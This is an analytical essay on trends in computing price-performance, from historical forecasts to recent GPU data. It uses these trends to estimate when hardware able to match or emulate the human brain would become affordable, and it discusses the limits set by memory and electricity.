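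Moravec's line held up fairly well at first. Extended to 2015, it put the price of a billion FLOP/s at about $1, whereas Grace estimated the actual price at $3. Kurzweil's projection was less accurate. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ operations per second by 2023, but Kurzweil's own data show about a hundredth of that. At one doubling a year, that is a delay of nearly seven years. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* extends his plot to the same year and still describes the trend as "essentially unabated", but a hundredfold shortfall is easy to overlook on a logarithmic plot that covers more than a century.

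*Trends in the cost of computing* (AI Impacts, 2015) found that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter of a century. But AI Impacts later reported that between 2011 and 2017 the cheapest hardware was improving at a rate of only tenfold every 10 to 16 years. It used both rates in a forecast of human-level hardware. In the least favourable case, hardware had to improve 433-fold, which would take 41 years at the slowest rate and less than 11 at the fastest.

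The 2017 estimate was partly for 32-bit arithmetic, but newer chips were improving faster at arithmetic on shorter numbers. A review by Epoch AI lists three doubling times that Bergal calculated in 2019: 4.4 years for 32-bit operations, 3.0 years for 16-bit operations, and 1.8 years for 16-bit multiplications and additions fused into one step. The last figure is based on only nine data points.

In a 2022 study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that 32-bit price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). It doubled a little faster, every 2.07 years, for the GPUs that researchers used for machine learning, though that difference could be due to chance. For the best-value GPU of each month, it doubled more slowly, every 2.95 years. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) also concluded that the cost of computing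 was still falling rapidly, but more slowly than before the mid-2010s.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 GPUs released between 2007 and 2025, with launch prices for about two-thirds of them. Epoch AI (2026) measured how much computing buyers actually got for their money in each quarter since 2023. The table compares these results with the older ones, with rates converted to doubling times where necessary.

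| Source | Period | Hardware and data | Speed measured | Doubling time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1945–1980 | Part of a series of about 250 devices | Standard computations | 1.9 years | History |
| Nordhaus | 1980–2006 | Same series | Standard computations | 1.1 years | History |
| Moravec | 1950s to 1997 | 150 computers since 1900 | Instructions | 2 years, falling to 1 | History |
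| Kurzweil | As of 2004 | Computers in general | Calculations | About 1 year | History |
| AI Impacts | About 1990–2015 | Four earlier data sets | Instructions or FLOP/s | 1.2 years | History |
| AI Impacts | 2011–2017 | Cheapest hardware | 32-bit peak and benchmark scores | 3.0–4.8 years | History |
| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | 470 GPUs | 32-bit peak | 2.5 years | History |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 32-bit peak | 2.5 years | Current |
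| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 16-bit peak | 2.0 years | Current |
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | Peak speed × bits per number | 1.7 years | Current |

The units are only loosely comparable. Nordhaus mostly used the time machines took to finish standard tasks, while the GPU studies use peak speeds from data sheets. Even tests of real tasks can disagree. When Nordhaus compared two popular benchmarks on the same 30 computers over 11 months, performance per dollar grew 24% a year on one and 38% on the other.

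### What the average dollar bought

Most studies of price-performance count every chip model once, so a chip that hardly anyone bought affects the trend as much as a bestseller. Epoch AI avoided this by weighting 24 models by sales. For each quarter it calculated

performance per dollar = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ),

where i runs over the chip models. TPP, total processing performance, is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, which gives 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. At its 2025 price of $26,000, that is about 6 × 10¹¹ per dollar. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, so TPP stays the same and a manufacturer can't normally raise it just by quoting the speed for shorter numbers.

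By this measure, price-performance grew by 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, after adjusting for inflation. The 90% interval is 36% to 66% a year, which corresponds to doubling every 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives 49% as the current rate.

Growth was very uneven. The next table shows total spending in Epoch AI's data for selected quarters, and its last column compares the average purchase with an H100 at its 2025 price.

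| Quarter | Spending, billions of 2025 dollars | Share spent on GB200 and GB300 | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Mid-2024 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Late 2024 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Mid-2025 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Late 2025 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Average price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, when buyers were still mostly choosing the H100. It then doubled in a year as they switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the GB200 and GB300. By the last quarter of 2025 most had switched, and the average rose only about 2% from the previous quarter.

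Because growth was so uneven, 49% a year is a slightly misleading summary. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. A fitted line is steeper because the data are flat at both ends and climb quickly in between. The price-performance of any one model hardly changed. The H100's improved by 25% in almost three years, as its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation made those dollars worth less. A laboratory that buys one machine therefore gains little by waiting a few months, unless a new generation arrives in that time.

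The average also depends on which chips buyers are allowed to buy. In early 2025 about a tenth of spending went on the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia could export under American rules. It offered only a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. When H20 sales all but stopped later in the year, the average rose without any technical progress.

Epoch AI used peak speeds and one typical purchase price for each chip, except the H100, so its data miss most later discounts and price rises. The prices don't cover the server around the chip. Epoch AI also priced Google's and Amazon's chips at procurement cost, which makes them look cheap. Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 received only 5% of the spending in the last quarter of 2025, though, and leaving them out lowers that quarter's average by about 6%. (Older Google chips are in a mixed category that is harder to remove.)

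### Why other measures grow more slowly

In an earlier study, Epoch AI divided the launch price of an eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight and adjusted the result with a price index for the data industry. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that study's rate as 30% a year. The rate reflects what manufacturers offered rather than what most buyers chose, and it covers a longer period, so the rapid switch to Blackwell affects it less.

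Del Sozzo and colleagues found faster growth at 16 bits, 41% a year, partly because they considered only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. They also counted each chip's fastest arithmetic units, whether ordinary units or the matrix units that Nvidia introduced in 2017, whereas Epoch AI had tracked the two kinds separately. This choice also makes a large difference to the estimated growth in chip speed, regardless of price. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, gives 36% a year for 16-bit speed, while Del Sozzo and colleagues give 62%.

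Rates for 32-bit arithmetic are lower. Del Sozzo and colleagues found 31% a year, close to the 33% implied by Epoch AI's 2022 study. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* also uses 32-bit speeds, with prices in 2024 dollars. Using 32-bit speeds makes chips from different decades easier to compare, but it understates progress for AI, since most training now uses shorter numbers and manufacturers have designed their chips for them.

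The 49% figure may also be too high because of the way the GB300 is counted. Nvidia made this generation unusually fast at 4-bit arithmetic. The B300, the GPU in GB300 machines, peaks at 4,500 teraflops with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 teraflops with 4-bit numbers, so halving the bits roughly triples the speed instead of doubling it. Its TPP is therefore 36,000 trillion bit-operations per second at 8 bits but 56,000 trillion at 4 bits.

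Epoch AI seems to have used the GB300's 4-bit speed. It rates the chip at roughly 200 times the performance of Nvidia's P100 from 2016. The P100 does 19 teraflops at 16 bits, or about 300 trillion bit-operations per second, and 200 times that is 60,000 trillion, which fits only the GB300's 4-bit speed. Using the 8-bit speed instead and refitting the trend to the same quarterly data lowers growth from 49% to about 40% a year, almost exactly the 16-bit rate of Del Sozzo and colleagues.

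The higher rate applies to a buyer whose program works with 4-bit numbers, because that program gets the whole gain. For a program that needs 8 or 16 bits, 40% a year is the better estimate. On that basis, the average dollar spent in late 2025 bought about 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at 16 bits.

### Where the gains came from

Comparing the P100 with the B300, released nine years later, shows how much each kind of improvement contributed. The B300's 16-bit speed below is half its 8-bit speed, and its silicon area is based on an assumed two chips of about 800 square millimetres each.

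| | P100 (2016) | B300 (2025) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 610 mm² | About 1,600 mm² | 2.6 |
| Transistors per mm² | 25 million | About 130 million | 5.2 |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per transistor | 1,240 | 10,800 | 8.7 |
| **16-bit speed** (product of the above) | 19 teraflops | 2,250 teraflops | 118 |
| Gain from 4-bit numbers | Not available | 14,000 teraflops | 6.2 |
| **Fastest speed at any length** | 19 teraflops | 14,000 teraflops | 737 |
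| Price in 2025 dollars, from Epoch AI | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

A dollar buys about 21 times as much 16-bit computing speed as it did in 2016, a gain of 41% a year. Counting 4-bit operations as equal to 16-bit ones raises the gain to 134-fold, or 72% a year. Epoch AI's method gives a 37-fold gain.

The largest single factor in 16-bit speed is the extra work that each transistor does, and most of that probably comes from matrix units. An ordinary arithmetic unit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. A first-generation matrix unit multiplies two 4 × 4 blocks of numbers in one clock cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and additions. It reads 32 numbers, while ordinary units would read 128. For n × n blocks, the unit reads 2n² numbers and does n³ multiplications, so doubling n doubles the arithmetic for each number read. The chip then uses a smaller share of its area and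 energy to move data and instructions. Higher clock speeds may also have contributed a little.

Nvidia also made room by removing hardware that AI doesn't need. The B300 has few units for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations often rely on. AMD's competing MI355X is 63 times as fast at 64 bits, although the two chips are close in speed at 16 bits.

This breakdown also explains why Nvidia reports much faster progress. According to "Huang's law", named after the company's chief executive, AI performance grew 1,000-fold in the eight years to 2024. The calculation starts with the P100's 19 teraflops at 16 bits and ends with 20,000 teraflops at 4 bits, with structural sparsity. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this mixes numbers of different lengths and rests on only five GPUs. Without sparsity, the last chip's speed halves, and at 16 bits it falls by another factor of four, which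 leaves a gain of about 130-fold.

### Which gains can continue?

The numbers used in computing can't get much shorter. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Each halving also loses accuracy, and converting a program to shorter numbers takes extra work that often has to be tailored to that program. Even if 2-bit arithmetic proves good enough for some AI programs, this source of growth can provide at most one or two more doublings.

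Designers can still enlarge matrix units, but they can replace ordinary units with them only once. Nvidia has already removed most of the B300's 64-bit arithmetic, so little is left to cut. Further gains will have to come from larger blocks and better circuits, and will probably be smaller than the first ones.

Manufacturers can keep making GPUs faster by joining more chips together, but this doesn't make them better value, because buyers pay for the extra silicon, memory and cooling. Transistor density is still rising, though more slowly than before, and the cost per transistor has roughly stopped falling. That alone need not stop computing from getting cheaper, because making the transistors accounts for so little of an AI chip's price. If Nvidia doubles a GPU's speed by using twice as many transistors and charges only slightly more, the buyer still gets more computing per dollar.

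Del Sozzo and colleagues found that launch prices for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose by 15% a year between 2007 and 2025, and by 23% a year for the fastest model of each year. Part of that increase paid for bigger chips and more memory, and part went into Nvidia's profit. Competition could reduce that profit and lower prices, but only as a one-time cut. AMD's fastest GPU of 2025 was already 12% faster than Nvidia's at 16 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that this is enough to persuade many customers to switch, partly because Nvidia's software is better and more widely used.

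Growth of 40% a year therefore looks hard to sustain from the same sources. Similar worries about processors in the 2000s proved right about clock speeds but wrong about computing as a whole, because nobody then was expecting matrix units. Another design change may keep growth going again, but forecasters can't predict when.

### Memory has improved much more slowly

All these rates are for arithmetic. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory capacity per dollar for Nvidia data-centre GPUs has grown by only 9% a year, which doubles it every eight years. Memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip can fetch data) per dollar has grown by about 8% a year, doubling every nine years.

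The two GPUs in the worked comparison show the same gap. The P100 had 16 gigabytes of memory and the B300 has 270, which is 17 times as much. For each dollar, that is only three times as much, compared with 21 times for 16-bit speed. (Both chips use stacks of DRAM beside the processor, called high-bandwidth memory or HBM. Its introduction in 2016 more than doubled the top bandwidth, but it also made GPUs more expensive.)

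This matters most for a program that imitates the brain synapse by synapse. If bandwidth is the bottleneck, the amount a dollar buys grows 8% a year and takes 31 years to increase tenfold, compared with seven years for 16-bit arithmetic.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Older accelerators became slightly cheaper in 2025. In Epoch AI's data, the typical price of an H100 fell from $28,000 in 2024 to $26,000 in 2025. These are purchase prices, and rental prices can move differently when computing capacity is scarce.

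Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025, before Nvidia's Rubin generation. If a Rubin GPU costs the largest customers $55,000, as Morgan Stanley estimates, it offers about 7.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar at 16 bits, compared with about 6.8 × 10¹⁰ for the GB200 in late 2025. At 8 bits, where Nvidia widened the arithmetic units, Rubin offers more than twice as many FLOP/s per dollar as the GB200. Epoch AI's average will therefore probably jump again as buyers switch to Rubin, but people who need 16-bit arithmetic will benefit little.

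Price-performance looks worse for complete racks. At the prices analysts and suppliers have given for the Vera Rubin rack, its 16-bit price-performance is between half that of the GB200 rack and about the same. Its 8-bit price-performance is 1.1 to 2.4 times as good. That range is wide because both racks' prices are uncertain.

The DRAM shortage is one reason for the higher prices, and wafers are also getting more expensive. Neither change shows that the technology has stopped improving, and a shortage can end once new factories open. But laboratories have to pay current prices, and for some purposes a dollar spent on a whole machine in 2026 may buy less than it did in 2024.

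### The price of a given AI result

The cost of getting a given result from an AI program has fallen much faster than the cost of computing. A result can become cheaper because each operation costs less, because better software needs fewer operations, or because the seller accepts a smaller profit. In the forecasting formula, better software reduces the required speed R and leaves price-performance p unchanged.

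Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured this for language models between April 2024 and late 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens (pieces of text) that each model read and wrote during a test by the lowest price that any provider charged for them. The three tests covered advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified). For each one they fitted

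log(price of the test) = a + b × (transformed score) + c × time.

The equation compares models with the same score, so c gives the yearly change in price for a fixed level of ability. A value of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The main results use only models that were better or cheaper than anything before them.

| Test | All models | Models anyone can run | Same, after removing cheaper hardware |
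|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 5.3 times a year | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Software repairs | 4.7 | Too few data | – |

They estimate that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year overall. To separate the causes, they first looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies compete to offer these models, so prices should stay close to hardware costs, and a fall is less likely to reflect shrinking profits. They then multiplied the result by 0.7 to remove the effect of a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs. They estimate that better algorithms account for the remaining fall of about threefold a year.

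The hardware adjustment may contain a small error. They cite Epoch AI's figure of a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which reduces the cost of a fixed amount of computing by only 23%. Correcting this raises the gain from algorithms to about 3.6 times a year, while using the newer 49% rate lowers it to 3.1. Their conclusion holds either way, because hardware accounts for a quarter or less of the fall, measured on a logarithmic scale.

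However, the estimate is sensitive to which models they include. When they include all open-weight models instead of only the leading ones, the price of answering the science questions falls by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and the 90% interval includes a rise. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for speed or other abilities rather than the lowest price for a given score on these tests. They also left out cases where a model's price went up, usually because a cheap provider had stopped offering it. For software repairs, they had only 13 data points on the main measure, too few to be confident that the price fell.

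On the science questions, prices fell fastest for models in the highest band of scores, at 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest band. But the typical cost of running a test stayed level or rose, because the newest models were larger and wrote much longer chains of reasoning before answering.

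## When does brain-scale computing come within this price range?

Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to do a brain's work. A laboratory with $3 million could have bought that much computing by 2016, and one with $200,000 could have by 2020. The published figure for emulating the brain's spiking network is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and a machine that fast will probably be available for $3 million in the mid-2030s. Emulations with more biological detail won't fit the budget until about 2050 at the earliest, and by then the electricity may cost more than the machine.

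### What the money buys at chip prices

In the last quarter of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, according to Epoch AI. Dividing by 16 gives 8.75 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar at 16 bits, so the two ends of the price range buy

$200,000 × 8.75 × 10¹⁰ = 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

$3,000,000 × 8.75 × 10¹⁰ = 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

At this price, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s costs $11.4 million. If price-performance keeps growing by 49% a year, the cost falls to $3 million in

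t = ln(11.4 / 3) / ln(1.49) = 3.3 years,

or the spring of 2029. The electrophysiology level of emulation, at 10²² FLOP/s, costs $114 billion and takes 26 years to reach $3 million.

These dates are too early because they are based on the assumptions that the chips gained as much at 16 bits as at 4 bits, that a buyer needs only chips, and that programs run at peak speed.

### From chips to a working machine

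Nvidia's latest upgrade, from the GB200 rack to the GB300, did not increase 16-bit speed. Nvidia's data sheets list both racks at 360 petaflops for 16-bit numbers with structural sparsity, which is 180 without it, while the 4-bit speed without sparsity rose from 720 to 1,080 petaflops. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* also describes the upgrade as improving only 4-bit speed and memory. The 16-bit average is therefore the 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar given earlier.

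The chips also need a computer around them. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 Superchip costs up to $70,000* puts the price of a unit of two GPUs and an ordinary processor at $60,000 to $70,000. A $3 million rack holds 36 of these units, which account for $2.2 to $2.5 million of its price. The other 16% to 28% of the price covers the rest of the rack.

A smaller machine gives a more precise figure. *TS4-131188947*, a configuration page from the server builder Exxact, priced a complete machine with eight B300 GPUs at $413,237 in October 2025, before tax and any discount. Nvidia says its own eight-GPU version, the DGX B300, reaches 72 petaflops at 8 bits with sparsity. Halving that once to remove sparsity and again to get to 16 bits leaves 18 petaflops. The Exxact server therefore offers 4.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, about half the chip-price figure. At the prices Tom's Hardware reports, the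 GB200 rack offers more, at 5.3 to 6.4 × 10¹⁰, and the GB300 rack less, at about 3 × 10¹⁰.

Utilisation is harder to estimate because it depends on the program. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), an AI product director and an OpenAI engineer, estimated it in their forecasting-contest entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They gave Nvidia's H100 a best-case speed of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and thought it "might optimistically" average 10¹⁵. Their best case includes sparsity, which doubles the ordinary 8-bit peak, so their average is half of that ordinary peak. Half of peak is also the assumption used here, though it is rough and software can change it quickly. Nvidia reports that software updates made machines with B300-generation GPUs run one language model up to 2.7 times as fast as six months earlier.

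Halving 4.4 × 10¹⁰ gives 2.2 × 10¹⁰ useful FLOP/s per dollar at the end of 2025, so $200,000 buys 4.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and $3 million buys 6.6 × 10¹⁶. These figures treat machines as divisible. A laboratory with $200,000 can't buy half of an eight-GPU server, but it can buy a server with fewer GPUs. Together, the corrections reduce performance per dollar by a factor of four, equivalent to about four years of progress.

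### The dates

The table uses three growth rates for price-performance. The slow rate is 20% a year, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered realistic for GPUs after excluding the fast progress before 2008. The central rate is 40%, the best estimate for chips at 16 bits. The fast rate is 66%, the top of Epoch AI's interval.

The central rate may be slightly high, judging by the prices of complete machines. The Foresight Institute's price from about 2009 for GPUs installed in a full system was $2,500 per trillion operations a second. The Exxact server costs $23 for the same performance, an improvement of 33% a year. Measured from Nvidia's DGX A100 of 2020, the improvement is only 26% a year.

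Dates appear in the order slow, central, fast. Where the budget already covers the estimate, the table gives a year by which machines then on sale could supply that much computing, with several combined if necessary. The table ignores the cost of linking them.

| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Cost at end of 2025 | Within $200,000 | Within $3,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec, in instructions) | $4,500 | By 2016 | By 2009 |
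| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith, probably enough) | $45,000 | By 2020 | By 2016 |
| 10¹⁶ (Hall, Kurzweil) | $450,000 | 2030, 2028, 2027 | By 2020 |
| 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's range) | $4.5 million | 2043, 2035, 2032 | 2028, 2027, 2026 |
| 10¹⁸ (spiking network, as printed) | $45 million | 2055, 2042, 2036 | 2040, 2034, 2031 |
| 10¹⁹ (spiking network, recalculated) | $450 million | 2068, 2048, 2041 | 2053, 2040, 2035 |
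| 10²¹ (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, upper figure) | $45 billion | 2093, 2062, 2050 | 2078, 2054, 2044 |
| 10²² (electrophysiology) | $450 billion | 2106, 2069, 2054 | 2091, 2061, 2049 |
| 10²⁵ (metabolome) | $450 trillion | 2144, 2090, 2068 | 2129, 2081, 2063 |

The lower rows are more arithmetic than forecast, because nobody knows whether computing will keep getting cheaper at any of these rates for another fifty years.

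A recent estimate for emulation falls in the middle of the table. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that emulating one person would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents (1 to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at peak) and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At Exxact's price, this hardware would cost $230 to $920 million, which at the central rate would fall to $3 million between 2038 and 2043. It could run the emulation at up to five times human speed, so hardware for a slower emulation would reach $3 million sooner. The same source gives expert timelines for emulating a human brain of the mid-2040s at the earliest, unless general AI arrives first and speeds up the work. On those numbers, scanning and modelling the brain would delay emulation for longer than the price of hardware would.

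### What moves the date most

The next table starts from the central case for 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at $3 million, which gives 2034, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | New date | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | By 2016 | At least 18 years earlier |
| Brain needs 10²² FLOP/s | 2061 | 27 years later |
| Budget of $200,000 | 2042 | 8 years later |
| Growth of 20% a year | 2040 | 7 years later |
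| Growth of 66% a year | 2031 | 3 years earlier |
| Program works with 4-bit numbers | 2028 | 5 years earlier |
| Chip prices and peak speed | 2029 | 4 years earlier |

The estimate of the brain's computing power matters most because the published figures differ so much. Even a forecaster who knew the price of every chip until 2040 could not predict the arrival of brain-scale hardware to within decades without first deciding how much biological detail matters.

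The slow and fast growth rates give dates only two years apart for 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at $3 million, but 42 years apart for 10²² FLOP/s at the same price.

### Memory and electricity

All of these dates assume that memory can supply data fast enough to keep the chips busy. A program that fetches each synaptic weight for a single use would run far below half of peak. The Exxact server can fetch about 6.4 × 10¹³ bytes a second. At one operation per byte, Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take nearly 16 servers, or $6.5 million, which is more than twice the top of the price range. Memory bandwidth per dollar has grown by only 8% a year. At that rate, the cost would fall to $3 million in about 2035 and to $200,000 in about 2071.

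That is close to a worst case. Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers halves the cost, and running many copies of one program together lowers the cost per copy. Even so, the table's "by 2016" holds only for software that reuses its data well, which most neural networks do but a literal simulation of one brain might not.

The weights must also be stored. Moravec's 10¹⁴ bytes would fill the GPU memory of 48 DGX B300 machines, which would cost about $20 million at Exxact's price per server. Ordinary server memory is much cheaper but much slower. Exxact charged $7,568 for an extra terabyte, so 10¹⁴ bytes would cost about $740,000, not counting the extra servers needed to hold the memory.

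Further down the table, electricity can cost more than the machine. The Exxact server draws about 15.5 kilowatts, so reaching 10¹⁸ useful FLOP/s with these servers would take 1.7 megawatts. At the electricity price and cooling overhead used earlier, that power would cost $163 an hour, more than the $114 an hour that a $3 million machine costs when its price is spread over three years.

Chips are becoming more energy-efficient, but more slowly than they are becoming cheaper. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give 2.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per watt for Nvidia's eight-GPU machine of 2017. The Exxact server reaches 1.2 × 10¹², a gain of 19% a year. If that rate continued, the electricity for 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would fall to about $40 an hour by 2034, which is affordable. But a machine with 10²² FLOP/s would cost $3,500 an hour to power in 2061, even though its purchase price would have fallen to $3 million.

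Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered energy a far harder problem than the cost of making chips, because competition and larger factories can't remove the physical limits on efficiency. They seem to be right for the highest estimates of the brain's computing power, so the purchase price alone is a poor test of whether anyone could run such a machine.

### How the old forecasts did

A forecast of brain-scale hardware can be wrong about the price of computing or about the brain, but only the price can be checked against the record. The table compares each forecast with the peak 16-bit speed per dollar of a complete machine, which was 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s in 2020 (the DGX A100) and 4.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the end of 2025 (the Exxact server).

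| Forecast | For | Predicted FLOP/s per dollar | Compared with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 2020s | 3 × 10¹⁰ | Reached by 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | About 2020 | 10¹³ | About 800 times too high |
| Hall, 2007 | About 2020 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 2.5 times too high |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, ordinary computers | End of 2025 | 2.3 × 10⁹ | 19 times too low |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, supercomputers | End of 2025 | 7.5 × 10¹¹ | 17 times too high |
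| Grace, 2015 | End of 2025 | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 3.6 times too high |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | End of 2025 | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | Almost exact |

Moravec did best of the early forecasters. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or roughly 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, during the 2020s, and $1,000 worth of a 2025 server has a peak of 4.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He was right partly because two errors cancelled. Computing improved more slowly than the yearly doubling he saw in the late 1990s, but chips gained from matrix units and shorter numbers, which he hadn't counted on. He was badly wrong about memory. He expected the machine to have a byte for every instruction per second, and even ordinary server memory of that size costs hundreds of times his $1,000 budget.

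In the same year, Nick Bostrom, who later worked with Sandberg on brain emulation, made a forecast that depended on the fastest computers, whatever they cost. Bostrom (1998) expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ operations per second between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. Both dates were right. IBM's Roadrunner had passed 10¹⁵ by 2008, and *New report on how much computational power it takes to match*, a post announcing Carlsmith's report, put Japan's Fugaku at about 4 × 10¹⁷. But supercomputers got faster partly because governments paid more for them. Fugaku cost about $1 billion, and Roadrunner roughly $100 million.

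Kurzweil's hardware forecast was the worst. If the peak speed of a $1,000 computer grows 40% a year, it will reach his brain estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2042, more than twenty years later than he predicted. His brain estimate explains little of the error, because with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ the date would still be about 2035.

In the book passage on the Foresight Institute's page, Hall expected 10¹⁶ operations per second at the price of a PC in the late 2020s. That forecast is on course to fail, as Kurzweil's did. But Hall's best guess at what an AI would need was 10¹³·⁵ operations per second, and he was roughly right to expect a $1,000 machine of that speed around 2020. Data-centre GPUs were then about three times too expensive, but the games cards he had in mind were cheaper.

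In 2009 Hall thought his forecast had been far too cautious. He was surprised to find that graphics cards had put a machine of this speed "within reach of a hobbyist". At $500 for two teraflops, the cards would have cost about $7,900. If prices had then fallen at the rate in his version of Moore's law, the same speed would have cost $1,000 by about 2013, but it took several years longer. Switching from ordinary processors to GPUs had lowered the starting price, but it hadn't made prices fall any faster afterwards.

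### A million dollars or a hundred million?

Sandberg and Bostrom's forecast is usually quoted for a $1 million project. In their roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, they extrapolated the prices of ordinary computers and of supercomputers, and the supercomputer trend gave much faster progress. Grace reports the dates for their three most plausible levels of emulation as 2042, 2068 and 2087 for ordinary computers and 2019, 2033 and 2044 for supercomputers.

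The supercomputer dates seem to contain a mistake. The formula in the roadmap's appendix reproduces them only with a budget of $100 million, the cost of Roadrunner, the machine used to calibrate the formula. With $1 million, it gives dates seven or eight years later.

| Level | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers, corrected to $1 million | Central rate from 2025 prices, $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
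| Spiking network, 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2026 | 2037 |
| Electrophysiology, 10²² | 2068 | 2041 | 2064 |
| Metabolome, 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2052 | 2085 |

Their cautious forecast has held up well. In 2025, price-performance was about halfway between their two trends on a logarithmic scale, but its growth rate of 40% a year is close to that of the slower trend, so the later dates nearly agree. Even the 2019 date looks accurate if the budget was $100 million. In 2020, that bought about 500 DGX A100s, with a combined 16-bit peak of 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

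But Sandberg and Bostrom took their speeds from Linpack, a benchmark that uses 64-bit numbers. At 64 bits, the GB200 rack offers about 9 × 10⁸ FLOP/s per dollar, less than half what their slower trend predicted. The GB300 rack offers about 2 × 10⁷, only twice as much as Roadrunner did in 2008. A detailed neuron simulation that needed this precision would gain almost nothing from the newest AI hardware, and its builders would have to buy a different kind of chip.

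### Forecasts from 2015 to 2023

In 2015 Grace assumed that computing would become ten times cheaper every four years. At that rate, Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would cost $100 an hour by about 2019, or about $2.6 million for a machine that runs for three years. This was accurate, since Nvidia machines with that much computing fell below this price in 2017 if measured at peak speed, and in 2020 if measured at half of peak. Grace expected 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to reach the same price in 2027, but in the central case it will take until 2034.

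In 2017, AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that human-level hardware at human cost already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would come later. The forecast required between 4 × 10⁹ and 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per dollar. At peak speed, complete machines passed the bottom of that range in 2017 and should pass the top in about 2029, or 2031 if they run at half of peak. By the standard AI Impacts set, the middle outcome, arrival by 2040, therefore looks right. However, the forecast was hard to get wrong because its starting prices differed by a factor of 100 and its growth rates ran from 16% to 78% a year. Together, these allowed anything from 10⁹ to 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s per dollar by the end of 2025.

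Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at 0.4%. They defined transformative AI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, with enough chips and robots to do it on a large scale. They multiplied the probabilities of ten necessary steps, including a 16% chance that running an AI equivalent to a person would cost less than $25 an hour and a 46% chance that manufacturers would build enough chips and power plants.

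Their hardware forecast has been good so far. They expected price-performance to grow by about 27% a year, and complete eight-GPU machines improved by 29% a year between 2023 and late 2025, though that is a short test. They also thought progress was slowing, but much of the slowdown in their figures comes from including structural sparsity for Nvidia's 2020 and 2023 machines and not for its 2017 machine, which didn't have it. In those figures, speed per dollar rose 4.1-fold from the 2017 machine to the 2020 machine and 2.1-fold from there to 2023. Without sparsity, the gains are 2.0-fold and 2.1-fold.

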